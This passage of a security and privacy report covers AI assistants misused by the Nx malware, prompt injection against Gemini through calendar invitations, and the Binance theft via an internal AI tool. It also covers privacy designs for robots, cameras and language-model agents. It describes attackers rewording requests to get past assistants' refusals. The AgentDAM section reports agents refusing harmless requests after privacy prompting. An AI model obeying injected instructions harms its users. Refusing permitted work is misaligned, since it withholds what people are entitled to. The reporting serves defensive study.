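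| A search in the right place | Limits on which folders Gemini could open stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Many searches by all three covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files |

The assistants succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Wiz counted more than 20,000 leaked files from 225 users, but these contained fewer than 100 different secrets that still worked. Most were keys to AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

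Wiz counted more than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in this first stage, so the assistants accounted for less than 5% of them. Ordinary code stole nearly all the rest, and it also took the GitHub tokens that the attackers later used to expose private repositories. The attack would have done almost as much damage without the assistants.

The attackers reworded their request at least twice during the attack, and one of the new versions led to more refusals. They were evidently still learning what the assistants would do. Refusals were also unpredictable, since a model may accept a request it turned down a moment earlier. The refusals stopped some searches, but Claude still went ahead with the search about three times in four.

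### What an assistant adds for an intruder

The Nx malware and the assistants both ran under the developer's account, so the malware could already open the same files and gained no new access from the assistants. In the Copilot demonstrations, by contrast, the outsider had no access to the company's files, and the assistant supplied both the access and the search.

The assistants let the malware describe the files it wanted in words instead of using code to find them. That is of little use for stealing a login token, which has a known format and is usually stored in a known place. It would be more useful to a spy who wanted a company's plans for a new pump, because those could be in any folder and under any name. But the malware prompted the assistants only to list files, not to judge their contents. Wiz's numbers therefore measure how the assistants did at a job that ordinary code does well,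 and they are little evidence of how useful an assistant would be to the spy. They also come from the models of August 2025, which were much less capable than those of late 2026.

Wiz thinks that using an assistant may help malware get past security software, because the technique is flexible and new. But it is also less reliable, as the table shows. A program that carries its own search code can run whether or not the victim has paid an AI company's bill.

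The malware gave its request to the assistant directly, as the developer would, so this was not prompt injection. A filter that looks for suspicious text in emails and web pages would have had nothing to examine. The model could refuse only by judging the request itself. Gemini's folder limits did not depend on that judgement, and they stopped about the same share of searches on Gemini as refusals stopped on Claude.

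Nx no longer keeps a publishing key that somebody could steal, and a person must now approve each release with a second proof of identity. These changes make another tampered version of Nx less likely, but they don't affect what other malware can use an assistant to do.

### 405 samples, 12 on customers' computers

One attack on one programming tool does not show how common such malware is. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found only 12 of the samples on customers' computers. About 15 to 20 appeared in records of files that customers' security systems had sent for analysis.

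The other 97% were largely researchers' demonstrations, samples companies had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Some of the demonstrations could not have worked as crimes. For example, one type of ransomware directed payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money.

By Unit 42's description, none of the 12 used an AI assistant on the victim's computer. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with help from a language model. Another was a fake recipe app. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how criminals write malware but not how it behaves once it runs, so existing security software can catch it.

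That conclusion fits the 12 samples but not the Nx malware, which used AI on the victim's machine. The title is also misleading about the age of the evidence, because Unit 42's customer data ends in June 2025, two months before the Nx attack and more than a year before the review came out.

Another problem with the 97% figure is that it counts samples rather than victims. The recipe app was a single sample, yet it appeared at more than 50 organisations. The Nx attack used a handful of variants and hit 1,700 people. Even if only a small share of samples are in use, one of them can do a lot of harm if it spreads through software that millions of people trust.

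Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial reason to report that its products blocked every sample that reached a customer. Even if the claim is true, it covers only computers that run those products and malware that somebody had already identified. The review still helps counter the impression that criminals everywhere are using AI-driven malware, because most of the samples behind that impression never left a laboratory.

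### A calendar invitation that gives Gemini orders

The Nx malware had to get onto a developer's computer before it could use an assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that an outsider could give orders to Gemini without installing anything. They used prompt injection, placing instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. As with EchoLeak, the instructions took effect when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

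The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's website, its phone app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts, so the attacks had no victims.

Some of the attacks took stored data, including the user's emails and meeting details. Others revealed the user's approximate location through the web browser or streamed video of the user through Zoom. The researchers also made Gemini open windows and turn on a boiler in the user's home, delete calendar events, and give the user false or offensive messages.

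The Zoom attack is the most surprising because it went beyond Gemini's own data. Gemini could open other apps on the phone, including one that could use the camera. Someone who thinks of Gemini as a program that reads their mail would probably not think of the phone's camera as part of what it can perceive.

A burglar could combine several of these results. The calendar might show a week's holiday, the location might confirm that the user had left, and an open window would be a way in. Nassi and colleagues mention burglary when explaining why they treat an opened window as severe. But few homes have windows that an assistant can open, and most burglars don't choose a target that far ahead. Stolen emails and meetings are the more realistic danger, since nearly everyone who connects Gemini to a Google account has them.

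### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They scored each attack separately for impact and likelihood, then looked up the combination in a grid. They adapted this method from a standard for car security.

The impact score is the worst of the ratings for financial loss, disruption, danger to safety and loss of privacy. The likelihood score is the average of six marks from 0 to 3. They cover the equipment, skill and preparation time an attacker needs, how often the attack is possible, what the attacker has to know beforehand, and what the victim has to do.

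Suppose an attack needs only a laptop, little skill and less than a day's work, and is possible at any time. It gets 3 on each of those four. It gets 2 for requiring the victim's email address and 2 for requiring the victim to ask an everyday question:

*likelihood = (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7*

Anything from 2.4 upwards is "very likely". The table applies the researchers' grid to several of their own examples of impact.

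| Outcome | Impact | Risk if very likely | Risk if unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker learns the user's town or neighbourhood, or turns on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Attacker takes calendar events or opens a window | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Attacker takes emails or passwords, or records live video or sound | Critical | Critical | Medium |

With an attack this easy, even turning on a boiler is rated a high risk, which helps to explain why so many of the threats got high ratings. "Likely" here refers to how easy an attack would be. None of the six marks measures how often anyone has tried the attack or how often it works, so an attack that anyone could perform would score as very likely even if nobody had ever used it.

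The ratings are more useful as an argument about what attacks require. Nassi and colleagues wanted to correct a belief in the industry that attacking AI systems takes rare expertise, expensive computers and inside knowledge of the model. Their 14 attacks needed none of these, regardless of how the grid labels them.

### Google's response

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. By the time they published in August, Google had deployed several defences to all users. Gemini now requires users to confirm more of its sensitive actions, handles web links more strictly and uses additional software to detect prompt injections.

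The confirmations matter most for attacks that do something visible. A user who has asked about tomorrow's meetings has good reason to refuse a request to open a window, but is more likely to approve a request to open a link without thinking.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. In their grid, the theft of someone's emails remains a medium risk even when defences make it unlikely, because it would be just as harmful if it happened. Google says it validated its defences through "extensive internal testing", which is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders. It also called the researchers' techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although they had carried out the attacks on the working product and filmed them.

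Jarin and colleagues still got Gemini to email out private details in tests in mid-2026, after these changes. But they typed the requests themselves, so they did not test whether Google's detection software would have caught the same requests in an invitation.

### The Binance theft

Binance published its findings on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a detailed summary. The attack took almost five months and involved three engineers' computers.

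| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Tricked an engineer on the wallet team into downloading a tampered programming tool | Knowledge of the engineer's role and colleagues |
| September | Posed as an employer and gave a second engineer a job "assignment" containing malware | Control of the second engineer's work computer |
| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool | Control of the first engineer's computer and that of a third, who also worked on wallets |
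| 29 October | Used the third engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the first | About $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency |

A wallet here is a system that stores and sends cryptocurrency. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the attackers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, and that transfers went on for nearly four hours. The $8 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars. About $2.85 billion of the assets were later frozen, and Binance says it is repaying all customers who lost money. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

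Binance had detected the June infection, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the credentials, which is the right response to a stolen password. But it could not take back what the attackers had learned about who worked on the wallets, and that information was still correct in October.

### What is public about the AI tool

According to Muncaster, the attackers reached the internal AI tool through the second engineer's computer on 20 October and used the tool to compromise the other two machines. Binance also lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Since the theft, Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, so it evidently considered them part of the problem.

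Binance has not named the tool, described its normal job or explained how it led to the other two computers. The attackers may have told it to run commands on colleagues' machines, or tampered with it so that it passed malware to its users. In the second case, the language model might have played no part, and the tool would have been dangerous only because of its trusted connection to other employees' computers. Verkada's support server gave intruders that kind of trusted position in 2021 without any AI.

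No public evidence shows that the tool gathered information for the attackers. The possibility is worth investigating because a company's internal assistant can often search documents and staff records, which would have made it a good place to ask who could move money and how. Binance describes the attackers getting information in other ways. They learned about the wallet team from the June infection, found the second engineer through a profile on a recruitment site, and discovered an important credential on the first engineer's computer.

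*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, a larger role than Muncaster describes. The article's fuller account, given later, agrees with Muncaster's. In both, the tool helped the attackers reach two computers, and nine days later they used stolen credentials against the wallets.

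### Was the tool the only new thing?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim having AI, not the attacker having it. In his view the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the reused credentials, were familiar, and none of them needed a language model.

The published sequence of events supports him on the other steps. Criminals had used fake job interviews for years, and Binance's findings do not mention the attackers using their own AI. It is harder to say whether the tool's part was new, because outsiders do not know what it did.

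Segal also says this is the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Nx attack raised the same question 14 months earlier. It involved far less money, but the assistants were the victims' own, many of the victims were developers working for companies, and Wiz published much more about what the assistants did than Binance has.

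Segal also explains why an intruder might go unnoticed for a long time. An employee who suspects that a job interview was fake can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job on a work computer. Segal stresses that he has no information that this happened at Binance, where the attackers controlled the second engineer's computer from September until late October. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward, and that employees run unfamiliar code on a temporary, isolated system. Cybore sells software for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, but neither measure requires it.

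*Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported on 24 November that Binance had hired three outside firms to review its security procedures. If the AI tool logged the requests it received on 20 October, the log would show whether the attackers asked it about Binance's staff and systems or only used it to reach the next computer.

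## Cameras and robots designed to collect less

Most of the repairs in the earlier cases kept intruders out. A designer can also leave intruders less to find. A device can avoid capturing sensor data, capture it without keeping it, keep it without sending it anywhere, or send it encrypted so that the maker cannot read it. The table shows how each choice works against an intruder who has entered the maker's cloud or the owner's account, or taken control of the device.

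| Where the data stops | Intruder in the cloud | Intruder in the account | Intruder controlling the device | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never captured | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if software cannot undo the limit | Anything that needs the missing data, such as checking on a pet |
| Captured, not kept | Finds no recordings, but may see a live feed | Same | Sees everything live | Looking back at past events |
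| Kept, not sent | Stopped | Stopped, if the account gives no remote access | Not stopped | Easy control from outside the home |
| Sent encrypted | Sees scrambled data, and when it was sent | Not stopped, if the login also unlocks the video | Not stopped | Analysis in the cloud, and all recordings if the key is lost |

### Mapping with a laser

A robot vacuum mainly needs to know how far away things are. Many models measure this with lidar, a spinning sensor that times or triangulates reflected laser light. A vacuum with lidar and no camera can map a home without taking pictures, so an attacker cannot get images of faces or bank letters from it. But the owner cannot view the home remotely through it, and the robot is worse at telling a sock from a shoe.

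Lidar readings can still contain more than distances. *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner* (Sami, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes LidarPhone, the experiment that recovered speech information from a robot vacuum's lidar readings. Sound from a loudspeaker makes nearby objects, such as a waste bin, vibrate slightly. The vibration changes the brightness of the reflected laser light, and the lidar records the brightness along with the distance.

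A spinning lidar hits the same spot on the bin only five times a second, which is far too slow to capture sound. The researchers therefore took control of a Xiaomi Roborock and stopped the lidar from turning, so that all 360 readings from each turn fell on one spot:

*5 turns per second × 360 readings per turn = 1,800 readings per second*

That is still below the 5,000 or so needed for intelligible speech. Sami and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which of ten digits a loudspeaker had played, not to transcribe conversations. It was right 91% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but it had to be trained on recordings of the same voice.

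The 91% accuracy came from favourable conditions, with the speaker set's subwoofer on the floor near the bin. Accuracy fell to 63% with the subwoofer on a desk and to 57% without one. If errors are independent, an attacker with 91% accuracy has a 22% chance of getting all 16 digits of a card number right (0.91¹⁶), but at 57% the chance is only about 1 in 8,000. The attack is real, but it would be more useful for spying patiently on one target than for stealing many card numbers.

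Sami and colleagues propose a hardware interlock that stops the laser from firing unless the lidar is spinning. The owner would lose nothing, because the robot never needs to map while the lidar is still. They also recommend that manufacturers report the brightness less precisely. Cutlip adds in *Assistant Professor Nirupam Roy Presents New Wireless Security Research at SenSys 2020* that similar attacks might work on the infrared sensors in phones and motion detectors.

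### Cameras that never form a picture

Some robots need more than distances, so researchers have tried to build cameras that capture only what a particular task requires. Taras, Suenderhauf and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for Inherently Privacy-Preserving Vision in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, set a demanding goal: an attacker with full remote access to the robot should find no images and no way to reconstruct them. The team, from the University of Sydney and Queensland University of Technology (QUT), designed a camera that helps a robot recognise where it is:

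1. An array of tiny mirrors sends light from a single line or circle across the scene to a sensor with one pixel.
2. As the mirrors trace the curve, an analogue circuit keeps only the brightest and darkest values and discards the rest.
3. The camera repeats this for about 1,000 curves in random positions.
4. It digitises only the collected pairs of values, without recording which curve each pair came from.

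The result is a fingerprint of the place, which the robot matches to the closest fingerprint from an earlier trip. A thousand pairs make 2,000 numbers, while a 1280 by 720 frame has 921,600 pixels. The mirrors follow a fixed set of patterns, so an intruder cannot reprogram them to take a photograph.

Taras and colleagues simulated this camera using photographs from an office floor. With enough curves, it recognised places as accurately as a standard method that uses full images. They did not run an attack in that paper, but argued that reconstruction was doubtful because many different scenes would produce the same fingerprint. According to the University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024), the researchers later tried to rebuild recognisable images, failed, and invited others to try. A failed attack by a system's own designers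 is fairly weak evidence that the images cannot be rebuilt, since outsiders may think of a method the designers missed.

Even a perfect fingerprint leaks some information, because it has to identify a place. An intruder who also stole the fingerprints from the earlier trip could work out where the robot was, but not who was in the room.

The camera is also not ready for use in a robot vacuum. Taras told Orange, the French telecoms company, that the prototype measured 30 cm by 30 cm and that the main remaining challenge was optical filtering. Such cameras would cost more than ordinary ones. They discard too much detail for driverless cars, and a camera specialised for navigation cannot later be adapted to recognise spilled food.

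A more flexible design gives up some of this protection. *Pre-capture Privacy via Adaptive Single-Pixel Imaging* (2024) describes a prototype that builds up a picture gradually. While the picture is still unclear, software estimates where a chosen target is, and the camera avoids sampling its details. The resulting image is good enough for ordinary computer vision. The owner can change the target with new software and no new hardware, so an intruder who controls the software could presumably turn this protection off.

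Shutters and lights are much simpler. A sliding shutter that can only be moved by hand blocks the lens even if an intruder controls all the software. But a robot that steers by camera cannot clean with the shutter closed, and the microphone keeps working. A light wired to the camera's power supply warns people that the camera is on, but only if they are there to see it, and it does not block the lens.

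### Deleting or hiding what the camera saw

A robot can also take an ordinary picture, use it and delete it immediately. An intruder then can't see past pictures but can still see new ones as the robot takes them. The owner also has no record of a burglary or a fall.

Some systems keep the video but hide parts of it. The system in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) conceals objects the user has listed, such as faces, number plates and road name signs, while the robot works. It succeeded on average 97% of the time in tests with videos of various lengths and 94% in tests with increasingly complicated lists.

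The system also calculates a guaranteed minimum probability of protecting privacy throughout a run. In one demonstration this was 0.81, just above the user's chosen threshold of 0.80. That may be acceptable for a single trip, but over seven independent daily runs, the guaranteed probability of protecting privacy every time falls to 0.81⁷, or 23%. The real probability could be much higher, since 0.81 is a lower limit, but a home robot runs often enough for small failure rates to matter.

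Both methods start with a complete digital image, which an attacker who has broken into the robot may be able to copy before the software deletes or hides anything. They are more useful against someone who breaks into the system that receives the processed video.

### Vacuums that work without the cloud

A robot vacuum can keep its data at home by processing it on board. The American company Matic sells one that navigates by camera and does its own mapping and image recognition, so it doesn't need a cloud service to clean. It costs over $1,000, partly because the robot has to carry enough computing power.

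Valetudo is free software that replaces the maker's cloud on some existing robot vacuums. The maker's navigation software stays on the robot but exchanges commands with a program on the robot instead of a distant server. The owner controls the robot from a browser on the home network. Installing Valetudo requires taking full control of the robot first, which some owners will find difficult. It works only on models for which somebody has found a way to do that.

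Both designs would have prevented a fleet-wide intrusion like the one Azdoufal discovered by accident, because they have no shared server to query. The main drawback is losing the ability to control the device from outside the home. A reader's comment below Schneier's *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026) quotes The Verge's point that keeping this ability without a cloud server would require a private tunnel into the home network.

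As the Shark flaw showed, keeping images on the robot does not stop an intruder who gains access to the robot. Storing images there protects them much better when the robot has no permanent connection through which a stranger could send commands.

### Sending a map instead of a picture

A robot that relies on a remote computer to plan its movements can interpret its camera images on board and send only a map. Xu and Ayday, whose attacks on maps of simulated homes appeared in the opening section, also tested whether a less detailed map would reveal less and still be enough for planning.

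A robot completed every one of 1,000 trips with each of three map formats, and its routes were equally long with all three. One format kept the real positions and distances, one kept the shape of the floor but not its true scale, and one recorded only which spots connected to which.

| Map format | Trips completed | Altered map matched to the right home | Score for identifying the type of room |
|---|---|---|---|
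| Real positions and distances | 100% | 97% | 0.736 |
| Shape without true scale | 100% | 53% | 0.479 |
| Connections only | 100% | 78% | 0.558 |
| Simple baseline | | 5% | 0.100 |

The map without true scale worked perfectly for this task and leaked the least, so a robot that sends real distances reveals information unnecessarily. The map of connections contains no distances, yet it leaked more than the one that kept the floor's shape. When Xu and Ayday repeated the matching test on another set of simulated homes, the ranking of those two formats reversed. A designer therefore cannot assume that removing more detail makes a map safer, and has to test each format.

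Some information was easy to remove. When a robot had to go to a particular object, the researchers replaced the object's name with a region of the map. An attacker's score for identifying the object fell from a perfect 1 to 0.077, and the robot still reached its target 99.5% of the time. Blurring the shapes of obstacles was less successful. It reduced the score for identifying objects only from 0.704 to 0.556 and made the robot slightly worse at predicting collisions. All of these measures assume that the robot's own software is secure, since that software still holds the complete information.

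### Rebuilding a room from stored points

Another type of map stores three-dimensional points. Software compares photographs of a room, finds distinctive spots such as the corner of a picture frame, and calculates their positions. It saves each position with a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises how the spot looks. A robot or phone can later locate itself by matching its camera view to these points. The photographs are no longer needed, so developers often delete them to protect privacy.

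In *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (2019), Pittaluga and colleagues showed that the 3D points in a map can still reveal what a room looks like after someone deletes the photographs. They trained a neural network to turn the points, as seen from a chosen position, into a colour picture of the room. This worked even though the points were sparse and lacked some of the usual details.

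The same year, Speciale and colleagues proposed the line cloud as a defence in *Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization* (2019). It replaces every point in the map with a line through that point in a random direction. Somebody who steals the map knows only that each original point was somewhere on its line. The lines still restrict where a camera could be, so a robot that matches enough of them can find its position accurately.

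They recognised that if a system disguised the same map twice, a thief with both versions could locate each point by finding where its two lines crossed, so the disguise had to be permanent. A map with very many points might also reveal the room's structure through the density of its lines, but they thought this risk was generally small because maps used for finding a position usually have few points.

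In 2021, Chelani and colleagues showed that the density problem was serious by recovering approximate points from line clouds. The lines through two points 5 cm apart must come within 5 cm of each other, and they usually do so near the original points. An attacker who can tell which lines belong to neighbouring points can therefore estimate where each point was.

Other researchers then invented disguises that hid the neighbours better, including lines through pairs of points, planes instead of lines, and swapped coordinates. Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information*, defeated all the published disguises of this kind. They trained a program to find neighbours from the descriptors, which the map has to keep so that the robot can match them. For a line, the rest of the method comes down to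 one rule:

*estimated point = the place on its line with the smallest total distance to its neighbours' lines*

The recovered points were close enough to the originals to rebuild images from them.

An attacker may be able to learn what is in a room without stealing the map. In *Privacy-Preserving Representations are not Enough* (2023), researchers sent pictures of different objects to a positioning service, as an ordinary customer could. They could tell which objects were in a room, and roughly where, from the camera positions the service returned. This would work even if the service protected its map perfectly, and the researchers had no easy fix.

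Neural networks can also reveal a room's layout, though by then some developers thought these networks had solved the problem. Such a network learns a room so well that it can predict the three-dimensional position of everything in a camera image. It stores the map in its internal numbers, with no list of points to steal, and several papers called this private by design. *Seeing Through the Weights* (Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim by showing such networks hundreds of unrelated photographs and collecting the positions they predicted. A network trained on one room tends to place everything somewhere in that room, so the predicted positions gradually trace its walls and furniture.

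They scored the recovered shapes on completeness and accuracy, counting a point as correct if it was within 5 cm. Across seven small indoor scenes, the average score was 83 out of 100 for an attacker who could only send pictures and read the predicted positions, and 94 for one who had a copy of the network. They compared the recovered shapes with the shape the network had learned, not the real room, so mistakes in the network's map did not lower the scores. They also produced rough colour pictures with recognisable layouts. They have not yet tested the attack on a service that returns only the camera's position.

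*Revisiting Geometric Obfuscation with Dual Convergent Lines for Privacy-Preserving Image Queries* (2026) proposes a new line-based disguise for the images a device uses to query a server for its location. The raw image stays on the device, but the device still sends descriptors, which Chelani's team used in its attack. Pietrantoni (2025), in *Can we make NeRF-based visual localization privacy-preserving?*, trains a map on coarse labels for image regions instead of colours, so that it never learns identifying details. Nasypanyi and colleagues object that maps trained without colour still reveal the structure of the room.

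*Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026), which uses a cleaning robot as its example, also replaces photographs with obscured versions. Its researchers chose not to measure how private the result was because they think no single measure would suit every user and use. That is honest, but it leaves buyers with no measurement to compare. Because such disguises have been broken over the past seven years, anyone claiming that a room map is private needs at least to have the method attacked by someone who did not design it.

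### Pictures that need a key

Fixed optics also have a basic limit: a camera that removes information to keep it from intruders removes it for the owner too. Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, express this as an upper limit on the information in a picture:

*information ≤ sum over all components of ½ log₂(1 + s²P ÷ N)*

The formula divides a scene into independent components, such as coarse shapes and fine details, and limits how much information each can carry to any viewer, including an attacker. *P* is the strength of a component, *s* is how strongly the optics transmit it, and *N* is the noise in the sensor. A detail that reaches the sensor with 15 times the power of the noise can carry up to ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. If the optics transmit it a tenth as strongly, its power falls to a hundredth and it can carry at most about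 0.1 bits.

A landlord may want evidence if a short-stay guest damages a flat, while the guest wants privacy otherwise. A camera with fixed optics cannot satisfy both. Lian and colleagues built a camera that changes its optics randomly for every frame, so each picture is scrambled differently. The camera encrypts the settings it used, and someone with the settings for one frame can restore only that frame.

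The researchers used the prototype to photograph 2,578 face pictures from a public dataset. They then tested whether a face-recognition program could tell if two images showed the same person, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.91 on images restored with the right settings. Without the settings, almost none of the scrambled pictures contained a detectable face. A second program, trained on pairs of scrambled and clear pictures, restored some scrambled pictures well enough for a face to be detected, and recognition scored 0.67 on those. Excluding the failed restorations deliberately favoured the attacker, but 0.67 still means that some identifying information leaked.

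The recognition test is more informative than measures of picture quality. On a standard scale of picture quality, where higher is better, the best attack without the settings or training pairs scored about 14.9 decibels, against 27.8 with the settings. Lian and colleagues count 14.9 as a failed attack, but Nasypanyi's team reasonably counts its rebuilt rooms as a leak, even though they scored only 15.3. The same amount of blur might make a face unrecognizable but still leave the position of a bed visible in a picture of a room.

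*Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (2025) describes a cheaper prototype, costing around $100, that replaces the lens with a programmable mask. The paper gives a calculated effective key length of over 2,500 bits, compared with 256 for AES-256, a common encryption standard. A longer key takes longer to guess but does not protect against attacks that don't rely on guessing.

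Ordinary digital encryption is better tested than optical scrambling and already on sale. For example, Apple's HomeKit Secure Video analyses footage on a hub in the home and encrypts it before storing it in Apple's cloud, so Apple cannot watch it. Such encryption would have greatly reduced what the Verkada intruders could see. However, a readable image still exists inside the camera before encryption, and optical scrambling removes that image. But the prototype's software still has to set the scrambling for each frame. An intruder who controlled the camera might copy those settings as it used them and restore new pictures, but not old ones.

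### The vacuum that stopped working

An owner can try to add these protections to a product that lacks them, but the maker may be able to prevent it. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that an engineer named Harishankar noticed his $300 iLife A11 vacuum was constantly sending data to its maker. After he blocked the servers that received the data, but not the update servers, the vacuum soon stopped turning on.

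The service centre checked the vacuum several times and found nothing wrong, then refused further repairs because the warranty had expired. Harishankar took the vacuum apart and found that it had been mapping his home with lidar and sending the map to the maker. He also found a command logged at the moment the vacuum had stopped working. When he reversed the command, the vacuum started again.

The account comes only from Harishankar, and Tom's Hardware does not report any reply from iLife. He did not know whether a person had sent the command as a punishment or an automatic system had sent it. A reader suggested that the maker might want safety data from every robot it could be liable for. Tom's Hardware thought the vacuum's chip was too weak to process its own map, but Harishankar eventually ran the vacuum without the maker's servers, so at least some of the data collection was probably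 unnecessary for cleaning.

He got the choice back by building his own connectors and writing his own control software, which few owners could do. A maker that can switch off one vacuum remotely can probably switch off many, and an intruder in its cloud might be able to do the same.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws limit how much data a device may collect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. They must process only the personal data they need (data minimisation) and build this limit into their products and default settings. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of connected products, and it treats cloud services that a product needs to work as part of the product.

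| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR, including data minimisation |
| 10 December 2024 | The Cyber Resilience Act enters into force, with its duties still to come |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act's main duties, including data minimisation, secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access |

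The Cyber Resilience Act fills a gap in GDPR, under which a company that sells a camera and never receives its data has few duties, and a private person filming inside their own home is mostly exempt. From December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to minimise the data their products process, even if none of it leaves the house. Its reporting duty already covers products sold before then, but its main duties will not apply to those products unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. A vacuum that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore never be subject to the minimisation rule, although GDPR would still cover any personal data its maker received.

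Under both laws, what data is necessary depends on the purpose, which the maker largely chooses. A company that advertises its vacuum as a way to check on the dog needs a camera and a video connection, so minimisation does not oblige it to use lidar instead. The rule is more demanding when two kinds of data serve the same purpose equally well. Xu and Ayday's robots completed every trip using a map with no true scale, which would make it harder for a maker to argue that navigation requires real distances.

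Neither law expressly gives owners the right to a vacuum that keeps cleaning after they block its data collection. An EU owner in Harishankar's position could still have an argument under GDPR. If a company relies on consent to collect data, regulators and courts must consider whether it required customers to consent to the collection of data that the service did not need.

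## Language-model agents designed to see and remember less

The designer of a robot vacuum knows in advance what the robot has to do and can leave out sensors it doesn't need. A general assistant may book a doctor's appointment in the morning and prepare a tax return in the afternoon, which require different data. Its designer can't settle in advance what data it should see, so the system has to select the data for each task.

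Suppose Priya asks her assistant to book an appointment with her doctor next week. The assistant has to email the clinic, read the reply and choose a time when she is free. The table compares what this task requires with what an assistant connected to her accounts can typically access.

| | What the booking needs | What the assistant can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, date of birth, phone number | Any document in her files, including passport scans |
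| Calendar | Free hours next week | Every entry, with its guests and notes |
| Mail | The clinic's messages | The whole mailbox |
| Health | The reason for the visit | Years of letters and test results |
| Memory | Which clinic she uses | Notes from all her earlier conversations |
| Actions | One message and one calendar entry | Messages to anyone, and changes to any entry |

If the clinic's reply contains a prompt injection, everything in the right-hand column is at risk. Researchers have tried to reduce what that column contains in four ways: filtering data before the model sees it, separating planning from the reading of untrusted text, limiting which powers a single session can combine, and making permissions and memories expire.

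### Filtering personal data for each task

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, proposed the filter. In Priya's case it would work like this:

1. Priya states the task before the assistant has any contact with the clinic.
2. A filtering model compares the task with her stored data and selects the items the task needs.
3. A conversation model deals with the clinic, using only those items.
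4. If the clinic asks for something else, such as how often she exercises, the assistant asks Priya whether to share it.

The clinic's messages never reach the filtering model, so a dishonest clinic cannot influence which items that model selects. The clinic may still deceive the conversation model, but it can get only the selected items.

The researchers tested this with 20 invented people, each with 26 personal details, and eight tasks, including answering questions from a doctor's office. An outside party asked for one detail at a time, and in the attacks it also made up a story to justify the request. The table gives results for an easier subset of six tasks and 20 details.

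| Model | Private details withheld under attack: no filter | With filter | Appropriate details shared, no attack: no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

The filter greatly improved privacy with every model. With Gemini Ultra, it also held back about one in ten of the details the task legitimately needed. Priya's assistant would have to ask her for the missing details or fail to complete the task.

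A filter can be wrong about what a task needs, and the test measures this imperfectly. Gemini Ultra itself labelled which details were appropriate to share, although the researchers inspected its labels. It labelled a home address as inappropriate for all eight tasks, though a real clinic may well ask for one. It also labelled holiday preferences as appropriate for a job recruiter to ask about.

The filter also depends on a precise request. When the researchers told it only the general area, such as health or scheduling, the share of private details it withheld fell from 97% to 69%, even without an attack. A request like "sort out my week" gives the filter little basis for deciding what to withhold.

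Later designs apply the same idea at other points. *Minim* (2026) filters data locally before an agent receives it, and *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites an agent's requests to its tools to expose less personal data.

### What web agents share without an attacker

An assistant can also reveal too much when nobody is trying to trick it. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a code-sharing site. Each task came with a private conversation, email thread or set of notes that mixed what the agent needed with sensitive details it didn't. In one task, the agent approved a code change and left a short comment as asked, but the comment also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

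The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, avoided such leaks in 54–90% of tasks. The researchers then added instructions that explained what counts as sensitive and gave worked examples. This raised the range to 82–94%, but every model completed fewer tasks. GPT-4o's rate of avoiding leaks rose from 64% to 92%, while its completion rate fell from 46% to 42%. In most of the lost tasks, the agent refused a harmless request.

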